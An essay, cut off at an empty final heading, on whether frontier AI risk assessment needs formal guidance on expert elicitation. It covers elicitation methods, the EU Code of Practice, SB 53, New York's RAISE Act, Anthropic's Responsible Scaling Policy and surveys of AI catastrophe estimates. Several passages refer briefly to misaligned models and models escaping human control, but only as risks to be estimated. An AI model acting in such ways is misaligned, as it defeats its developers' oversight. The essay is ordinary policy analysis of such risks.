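# Whether frontier AI risk assessment needs formal guidance on expert elicitation

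## What expert elicitation is and what written guidance adds

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts, combining them and recording how this was done. It grew out of decision theory in the 1950s. Regulators use it when they must make a decision without the data to settle it. Experts have given estimates this way for valve failures in nuclear reactors, deaths from fine particles in the air and the odds of volcanic activity at a proposed nuclear waste site. Some agencies have also published written guidance on how to run and report an elicitation, for people who want others to rely on the results. The question is whether some authority should write such guidance for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

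Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a developer release a new frontier model that someone might use to kill a great many people. Nothing like that has happened yet, so the regulator has no past frequency to look up and phones three experts to ask how likely it is. Their answers are 0.1%, 2% and 20%.

The highest answer is 200 times the lowest, and the regulator doesn't know why. The experts may disagree about the world, one may have been thinking of the first year after release and another of the next thirty years, or one may be bad at turning beliefs into numbers. Elicitation is in large part a way of finding out which of these explains the gap.

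### From the question to the number

The organisers begin by defining the quantity they want experts to estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) has a good test for this. A clairvoyant who knows everything, past and future, should be able to answer the question without asking for clarification. A homeowner who wants to know the average lead concentration in the soil "at my home" fails the test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether that means only soil inside the property line, how deep to go, and whether to include soil under paving. Once these points are settled, the homeowner is asking for the average concentration today, in milligrams of lead per kilogram, in the top two inches of unpaved soil.

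"How likely is this model to cause a catastrophe?" also fails. The clairvoyant would need to know how many deaths make a catastrophe, by what date, with which safeguards on the model, and whether to count an attack that would have succeeded without the model. A better question might be "What is the probability that, within two years of release with the safeguards the developer has described, an attack kills at least 1,000 people and would have failed without the model?"

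Experts can misunderstand even a careful question. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) think that getting every expert to understand the question in the same way is probably the biggest challenge in expert elicitation. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes a project on human error in power plants. The team asked how likely a given condition was to lead to a given failure, but several experts instead estimated how often the condition arose. The organisers explained the difference at the start of the first workshop and kept repeating it through the second. One expert still answered the wrong question, and the lead organiser left that expert's numbers out. The regulator's 20% could be the same sort of mistake, and a phone call would not reveal it.

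Next come the people. NRC staff want a panel that covers the range of opinion in a field as well as its centre, and they found workshops hard to manage with more than six or seven experts giving judgments. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, suggest 10 to 20. They would go after variety of background and not worry much about eminence, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will give good numbers. (The difference in panel size probably comes from the format. The NRC's experts present and defend their views in a room, while Hemming and colleagues can run most of their procedure by email.)

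The experts then need some training, since many of them have never had to express a belief as a number. The aim is calibration, which means that an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events an expert considers 10% likely should happen. Organisers can check calibration with seed questions, whose true answers they already know or soon will. Some methods then give more weight to the experts who do well on these questions.

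Very small probabilities pose a separate problem. In an NRC project on leaking valves, the panel had to consider rates of around one failure in 100 million hours or lower, and most members did not normally work with numbers that small. The facilitator showed them a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes, which helped. But the practice questions had involved far larger probabilities, and the team concluded that their scale should have matched that of the real questions. A similar difficulty may have affected the regulator's 0.1%, which could be an estimate or a polite way of saying "very unlikely".

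Everyone also gets the same file of evidence, though practitioners disagree about when. NRC staff would send it at least a month before the first workshop, after the experts have had a session on cognitive biases. Hemming and colleagues would hold background material back until the experts have given a first answer, because people tend to anchor on the first figure they see, even an irrelevant one.

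Then each expert answers alone, in numbers, because words like "likely" are too ambiguous. The EPA task force describes an exercise in which members of one of the agency's science committees said what they meant by "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude, and the probabilities they gave for the two terms overlapped.

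For an uncertain quantity, such as a date, organisers often ask experts for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which an expert puts a stated share of the probability, so the 50% quantile is the median. If an expert's 5% quantile for the arrival of some capability is March 2028, the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that it arrives sooner.

Many people find quantiles awkward, so Hemming and colleagues ask for a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies in the range. Experts give the extremes first so that the best guess doesn't narrow the range. The analyst then adjusts everyone's range to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert expects a capability in 20 months, with a range of 10 to 40, and is 60% sure of the range. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which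 gives roughly 7 to 47 months. For the probability of a single event, like the regulator's catastrophe, the expert gives only a lowest, a highest and a best figure, because asking people how confident they are in their own degree of belief mostly confuses them.

Procedures differ in what happens after experts give their first answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) lists reduced social pressure as one of the method's major strengths compared with other group methods. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi. Experts answer alone, discuss the results with a facilitator, and then answer alone again. The analyst combines the second answers. The discussion is meant to expose different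 readings of the question and let experts test each other's evidence, and they don't have to agree.

Hemming and colleagues show the effect this can have, using a question about the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. In the first round, every expert but one put the figure at 0.5 or below, but the remaining expert's estimate was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. This is a single case, and taking the median would have removed most of the error without any discussion. But a median doesn't show whether the outlier knows something the others don't, and in the regulator's case that is most of what one would want to learn about the expert who said 20%.

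Better evidence comes from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), which found that pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones and that the discussion round improved both.

Aggregation is the rule that turns several answers into one, and the choice of rule matters a good deal. The ordinary average of 0.1%, 2% and 20% is 7.4%, while the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 1.6%. If the regulator's limit were 5%, the model would fail under the ordinary average and pass under the geometric mean, even though the experts' answers were the same. The research that NRC staff review does not show that any one rule is best in general. One study found that geometric averaging performed best when experts were independent and well calibrated, but that its performance fell relative to the ordinary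 average as they became less so.

The last step is to document the question, the evidence, each expert's answers and reasons, and anything the organisers left out. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) quotes the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) definition of elicitation as a "systematic, documented and reviewable process". Practice varies here too, as the NRC wants experts to stand behind their judgments by name, while IDEA organisers normally use code names.

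The regulator might still have estimates of 0.1%, 2% and 20% afterwards. An elicitation records what experts currently believe and why, but it doesn't create new knowledge about the world. The regulator would at least know that the three experts had answered the same question and where they disagreed.

### What an elicitation is not

An expert elicitation is meant to cover the range of credible views, including views that few experts hold, whereas an opinion survey needs a representative sample because it measures what a population thinks. Readers therefore can't treat an elicitation's results as a vote. The EPA task force quotes a warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not proportional to the probability that the view is correct.

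Organizers of a forecasting tournament ask many people questions that will soon have answers, then score their forecasts. Tournaments can overlap with expert elicitation. The developers of IDEA tested their protocol in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011, and found that past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable participants. But scoring requires known answers, and the regulator's question will have one only after two years, perhaps only because the disaster has happened.

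"P(doom)" is a personal probability of AI-caused disaster that people offer in interviews and online. They usually give it without an agreed definition of doom, a date, a shared body of evidence or a second look, so even a sincere and well-informed number has the same problem as the three phone calls.

### Protocol, guidance and rule

A protocol, such as IDEA, is a way of running one study. Guidance sets out what an authority expects of every study submitted to it, and can allow more than one protocol. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) covers three: Delphi; the Sheffield method, in which a group works towards a shared distribution; and Cooke's method, which weights experts by their results on seed questions.

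A binding rule differs from guidance because breaking it has legal consequences. According to a notice at the front of the NRC document, legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders, not in reports of this series. Organisers may depart from the NRC's process, but they must then explain how their own method meets the same basic principles or why it doesn't. The EPA's white paper has even less authority, since the task force states that it is not official guidelines or policy. In practice the boundary is a little unclear, since *Review of SEE guidelines*, a table of documents on structured elicitation, lists a 2009 version of the EPA's work as "agency guidance".

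Written guidance is useful even when good protocols exist, mainly because a protocol leaves choices to its users, and some of them want a particular result. After seeing the three answers, a developer can choose the geometric mean to get a lower figure (1.6%), or a campaigner can choose the plain average to get a higher one (7.4%), and both can cite respectable literature. Guidance can require organisers to fix the question, the panel and the aggregation rule before any answers come in, and to publish the individual answers afterwards. It also lets a regulator compare this year's study with last year's.

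### The argument for guidance on AI

The case for extending this practice to frontier models has four premises:

1. Decisions about frontier models turn on probabilities that no record of past events can supply.
2. Those probabilities vary with whom one asks and how, by enough to change the decision.
3. Written guidance has reduced this fault in other fields.
4. The peculiarities of AI do not undo the benefit.

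Therefore some authority should issue guidance.

None of these is obviously false, and a critic could deny any of them.

A critic could deny that the decisions depend on probabilities. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for the risk it poses. They regard this as a gap and use the IDEA protocol to help fill it, but a critic could think that capability thresholds are good enough. A critic could also say that the record isn't quite empty, since Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks.

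A critic may accept that the variation exists but attribute it to honest disagreement, which no procedure should try to remove. Or the variation may be harmless, if every answer leads to the same decision.

It is unclear whether written guidance caused the good results of expert elicitation in other fields. Agencies that write guidance also tend to have money, patient experts and skilled facilitators, which may explain the results instead. Guidance might also have improved the paperwork without making the experts' estimates more accurate.

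The premise about AI's peculiarities may look the easiest to challenge. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind a talk by the engineer M. Granger Morgan, discusses topics on which no expert knows enough to make informed predictions. If AI catastrophe is such a topic, a careful procedure will only make guesses look more reliable than they are. The American Bar Association raised a similar concern about US regulation in 2003. Its comments, which the EPA task force reprints, warned of a "false sense of precision" where the underlying science is too uncertain. A critic can add that AI changes quickly, that many of its experts have a stake in the answer, and that there is little to test them on because such a catastrophe has no precedent.

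Finally, someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the benefits may not justify the large amount of time and money that good elicitation takes. Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap alternative to the science itself. An authority with a small budget and few staff might do better to use both for testing the models.

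## Where decisions about frontier models rest on judged probabilities

The first premise is that decisions about frontier models depend on probabilities that nobody can calculate from records of past events. In several places, the laws and company policies that govern these models require somebody to judge how likely something is or when it will happen, but most of these judgments can be expressed in words instead of numbers.

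### Three quantities that people run together

People who talk about "the risk from AI" may mean the date when a model will first be able to do something dangerous. An estimate of that date is called a capability-arrival forecast. They may instead mean the chance of harm once a model has that capability, or the chance of an AI catastrophe from any cause, whichever company's model is involved.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, some model will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a 2% chance that, if this happens, someone will use such a model to kill at least 1,000 people by the end of 2030. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2%. The expert also worries about cyberattacks and models that escape human control, and so puts the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by the end of 2030 at 10%. If asked how big the risk is,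 the expert could honestly answer 60%, 2%, 1.2% or 10%.

The evidence for these figures differs as well. A forecaster can extrapolate test scores to estimate a date, and will often find out within a few years whether the estimate was accurate. The chance of harm depends on how well the safeguards hold and how many people want to carry out an attack, and test scores provide little evidence about the number of would-be attackers. The all-causes figure has to include routes to disaster that nobody has thought of yet.

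### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale risks that come with advanced capabilities. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

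A provider that signs may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. To inform that judgment, Measure 3.4 requires it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. The estimate can take almost any form. The drafters' examples include a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros, "probability: unlikely" paired with "impact: high", and a one-word score such as "moderate".

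A provider whose three experts gave probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 20% could report the whole range, the geometric mean of 1.6%, "unlikely" or "moderate". Someone who reads "moderate" can't tell whether the provider expects a fairly likely small disaster or a very unlikely enormous one, because the word covers both probability and severity.

The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods might rule out the less rigorous options if it were clear what those methods were. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers themselves accept as best. The drafters name no method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Measure 3.3 has the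 same problem. It requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods to model each risk, which means working out the pathways by which it could come about.

Under Measure 3.1, providers can use expert interviews or panels to gather background information that isn't tied to one model, but they don't have to. Other methods include web searches, literature reviews, and forecasts of general trends. The drafters give examples of trends such as computing power and energy use rather than harm. Providers must take the information they gather into account when they estimate a risk, but they can decide how.

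Measure 1.1(2)(c) concerns systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger that a provider defines mainly by what a model can do. For each risk with tiers, the provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It may give a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other providers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

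Every provider that signs has to set tiers for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If 5 to 15 providers signed, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Code, would hold 20 to 60 of these forecasts at a time. It would struggle to compare them because each provider writes its own tiers and forecasts when it will reach its own next tier. One company might give 2028 for a capability level that a rival reached last year. One company's date might also be a median, while another's is the earliest date it finds plausible.

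Under Measure 4.1, providers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The uncertainties this margin might cover include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This is sensible, but a provider can only consider its past accuracy if its assessments could have been shown to be wrong. If a company gave ten 80% ranges for arrival dates and only five contained the true date, it has learned that its ranges are too narrow and that it should widen the next one. If it instead called ten risks "moderate", it will probably never find out how accurate it was.

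The Code is much stricter about testing models than about estimating probabilities. Evaluation teams need relevant expertise, as indicated by a doctorate or three years' work in the field, for example. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and qualified outside evaluators must normally take part. Providers must make the evaluations reproducible and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. The Code also has rules on "elicitation", which there means getting a model to show what it can do. Providers must also consider the probability that their safeguards will become more or less effective, which requires expert judgment.

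The measures on estimation contain nothing comparable about the people who supply the probabilities. A provider can decide how many people to ask, whether any should come from outside the company, what counts as harm and over what period, and how to combine the answers. It doesn't have to check anyone's calibration. But it must justify its risk estimates to the AI Office and, on request, explain why it relied on a particular state-of-the-art method, so a determined official could still learn a good deal by asking.

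### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

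The definition contains no figure for how likely such an incident must be before the risk is material. Presumably a chance of one in a hundred per year would count and one in a billion wouldn't.

The duties don't require a probability estimate either. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. A developer could do all of this with capability tests, without estimating any probabilities.

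SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. But a claim that a risk is "low" would be hard to prove false. Critics and the state could more easily challenge a figure such as "0.1%", so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer against giving one.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's law almost word for word in its definition of catastrophic risk and its duty to set thresholds.

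An earlier version went further by requiring companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A company can hardly decide whether a risk is unreasonable without some view of how probable it is. Legislators then repealed that article and replaced it with the one modelled on California's. Another bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* on minimum standards, would revive the idea by having regulators write rules to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" by July 2028. It was still in committee in May 2026.

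Both states will also collect reports of critical safety incidents and publish anonymised summaries each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. These summaries should add a little to the sparse record of past events. They will help most with questions about fairly frequent events and less with questions about catastrophes, which will hopefully be rare.

### What developers commit to in their own policies

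The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Murray and colleagues noted that other developers' frameworks also rely on capability thresholds.

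The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the capability thresholds but adds explicit judgments of risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the "absolute risk" that each threat still poses after safeguards, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. None of these judgments has to be numerical, although Anthropic does use numbers for capabilities. For example, its models can cross the threshold for automated AI research by being able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

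Anthropic also has to judge something close to the all-causes figure, the risk from the whole industry, to know which procedure to follow. If it concludes that this risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little, it must publish a further analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, its board must also approve the report.

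The Risk Report of August 2026 gives an example of these judgments. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic divided the risk from misaligned models (roughly, models that act in ways their developers would find unacceptable) into several parts. It treated each part as the product of three factors: the probability that the problem occurs, the harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. It then rated most of the factors with terms such as "high", "somewhat low", "low" and "very low".

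Verbal ratings such as "low" cannot be multiplied. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, multiplying a low probability of occurrence by a low unstopped fraction gives anything from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range even if everyone agrees on the facts.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. Readers can't tell from this phrase whether the company's best estimate had risen or the company had only become less sure of the same estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's account in *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests the latter. He writes that the company's individual claims implied "very low" and that it chose "low" out of caution. If Anthropic had given a median and a range, readers could have seen this directly.

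Anthropic still released the model, which a critic could take as a sign that such judgments have little effect on decisions. But "low" may have been just below the level that would have stopped the release. This is difficult to know because, under the policy, Anthropic weighs the risks against the benefits, with no fixed limit.

Outside reviewers have to work with the same vocabulary. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Because "very low" is so vague, readers can't tell whether METR thinks the risk is, say, ten times what Anthropic believes, or agrees about the risk and wants better reasons.

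### Could capability thresholds do the job alone?

A supporter of capability thresholds could reply that the vagueness is harmless because a company can decide without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. On this view, the company tests whether its model can help a novice make a weapon, then adds strong safeguards if it can and releases the model if it can't. Other people can repeat the test.

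I think the difficulty is easiest to see with numbers.

 

Suppose a government will tolerate one successful attack per century with the help of a given model, and the company can measure how often novices succeed when they use it. If 20 people a year would attempt an attack, a success rate of 0.05% reaches the limit. If there would be only one attempt every 50 years, the success rate could be as high as 50%. These thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and testing the model can't show which is right because the difference depends on how many people would try. Any threshold the company picks therefore assumes some rate of attempts, even if the company never considered it.

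The EU Code more or less accepts the point. Its glossary links each tier to "a certain level of systemic risk", and providers must justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. The capability levels in Anthropic's first policy were likewise meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

Companies need judgment to apply a threshold as well as to choose it. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as having crossed a threshold even if it has not. If he is right, companies actually rely on their own sense of how likely harm is, and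 the threshold is only a rough stand-in for it.

Not every release needs a precise probability. If a company set its threshold so low that everyone agreed the remaining risk was tiny, a rough judgment would be enough. But very low thresholds also catch many models that would have done no harm, and a company that wants to raise one has to argue about how likely harm is.

A company can also avoid absolute probabilities by comparing a new model with an old one. Under the European Commission's Code, a provider can skip some of the assessment work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as one already on the market whose risks it has found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A smaller or cheaper model can meet this condition, but a new frontier model rarely will, and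 new frontier models are the ones whose risks the regulator most needs to know.

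## How far AI risk estimates depend on who is asked and how

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to over 99%. This spread doesn't by itself show that estimates depend on who is asked and how by enough to change a decision, because some of it could come from people answering different questions.

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because respondents have different events in mind, partly because organisers recruit different kinds of people, and partly because the format of a question pushes answers up or down. The rest of the spread is real disagreement about the world. Guidance could remove nearly all of the spread caused by mismatched events and some of the spread caused by format. It could show readers how the choice of respondents affects estimates but not remove that effect, and it shouldn't try to remove real disagreement.

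### Different events

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This is a fairly good forecast by the standards of p(doom) estimates because it specifies an event and a deadline, but "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 90%.

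In the same week, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's figure beside the 25% given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An interviewer had asked Amodei for his p(doom) a year earlier. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, leaving no room for a moderately bad outcome, so he probably wasn't estimating the chance of any defined event. Journalists supplied their own events. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the bad outcome as a society-ending disaster, while Windows Central moved directly from the figure to white-collar jobs.

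Readers therefore can't tell which of the two is more worried about extinction. Amodei might put extinction at 5% and a lasting dictatorship at 20%, in which case Hubinger is at least twice as pessimistic about extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of a different event, "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which humans could survive. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected figures as high as 99.99% and noted that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who is on that list, gives 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses.

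Organisers of formal studies at least write the event down. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. For its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, it questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. One question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population that means more than 800 million deaths. The institute asked for the probability under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for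 the experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single figure for 2050 also requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would get 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, and someone who gave it a 75% chance would get 4%.

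The same survey also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability. So one panel gave probabilities for 2050 that ranged from 1% to 62%, depending on what had to happen and what the experts had to assume.

Another large study uses a definition that is too broad. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, from discrimination to weapons. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports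 a mean probability of a catastrophic outcome of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

In the estimate that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of proving catastrophic, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. The top level of MIT FutureTech's severity scale therefore includes both a $100 billion loss and a threat to humanity's existence. The financial threshold is not especially high. People reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that, with rapid AI progress, the figure for 2031 would be $93 billion or more, which is close to the threshold.

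The 24 figures are also hard to combine into an overall risk. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than the 21.5% that the chart in Scribner's article gives for the largest one, dangerous capabilities. The risks clearly do overlap, since one cyberattack could fall under dangerous capabilities, weapons and security flaws, but nobody can tell from the published figures by how much.

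Guidance could address nearly all of this, because organisers decide how to define an event. An authority could ask every study to include one question with standard wording, alongside the organisers' own questions.

The two studies' estimates would probably still differ somewhat if they used the same definition. LEAP's experts appear to think that, if their smaller event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying this by 62% gives about a 16% chance by then of any AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The MIT panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from just one of its 24 risks, with a threshold of a million deaths. Some of this difference may come from one team reporting means and the other medians, since a few very high answers raise a mean but barely change a median. The intangible harms may also account for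 some of it, and the two teams asked different people.

### Different people

The best evidence on how the choice of respondents affects estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters answered the same questions between June and October 2022. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%, an eightfold difference. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

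The experts' greater worry about AI may not come from knowing more about it, because they also differed from the superforecasters in other ways. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Experts were also far more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). One reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so readier to accept arguments for extinction risk. Nobody seems to have tested this, and comparing the medians can't rule it out.

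Some people also seem to give higher numbers whatever the risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used the tournament's data to compare the third of respondents most worried about AI with the third least worried. For a catastrophe with no obvious connection to AI, it reports forecasts of 0.14% from the most worried third and 0.01% from the least worried third. Knowledge of AI can hardly explain this fourteenfold difference, but a gloomy temperament or different habits in using small numbers could.

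The paper argues that the experts are probably too pessimistic, partly because superforecasters get feedback when their forecasts are too rosy. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the feedback comes from short-range questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Superforecasters also aren't always more optimistic than experts. Their median estimate for LEAP's smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

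Guidance can make it clear how panels are selected by requiring organisers to report how they found participants, who declined, who dropped out and how each group answered separately. But guidance can't settle which group is right about AI catastrophe, and splitting the panel equally between the groups isn't neutral, because someone still has to decide that an equal split is correct.

### Different formats

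The largest effect comes from changing the format of people's answers. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million. The institute published both results in its full 2023 report on the tournament.

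In the first case, the estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. Neither the higher nor the lower figure looks like a settled belief. A chance of 1 in 15 million would make the end of humanity this century fifty times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning.

The experiment doesn't show that the "1-in-X" format caused the difference in estimates, because respondents given that format also saw ten examples. Some were of extremely rare events, such as a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and respondents may have anchored on them. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the survey, pairing each format (percentages or "1-in-X") with either rare or common examples.

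These were also members of the public. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts had already thought about the topic and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems plausible, but experts could be thousands of times less susceptible than the public and the format could still affect their answers enough to matter. If changing the format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of ten and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the experts' 3% would become 0.3% and the gap between the two groups on AI extinction would disappear.

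Estimates of very small probabilities are known to be unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people tend to treat an unlikely event as impossible until someone makes them think about it, and then to overrate it. This may be part of why AI experts' answers to a single question, about extinction within five years, ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The blogger titotal presents that range as a puzzle in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Much of the range doesn't matter for decisions, since a regulator would do the same thing at 1 in 100 billion as at 1 in 100 million. But mistaking a 1% risk for a 10% risk could change what a government does.

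Guidance could require organisers to ask at least some of the panel in a second format and to publish both sets of answers. It could also set one format for all studies. This would make studies comparable, but if the format raised estimates, it would raise them in every study, and the agreement between studies would look more reassuring than it should.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

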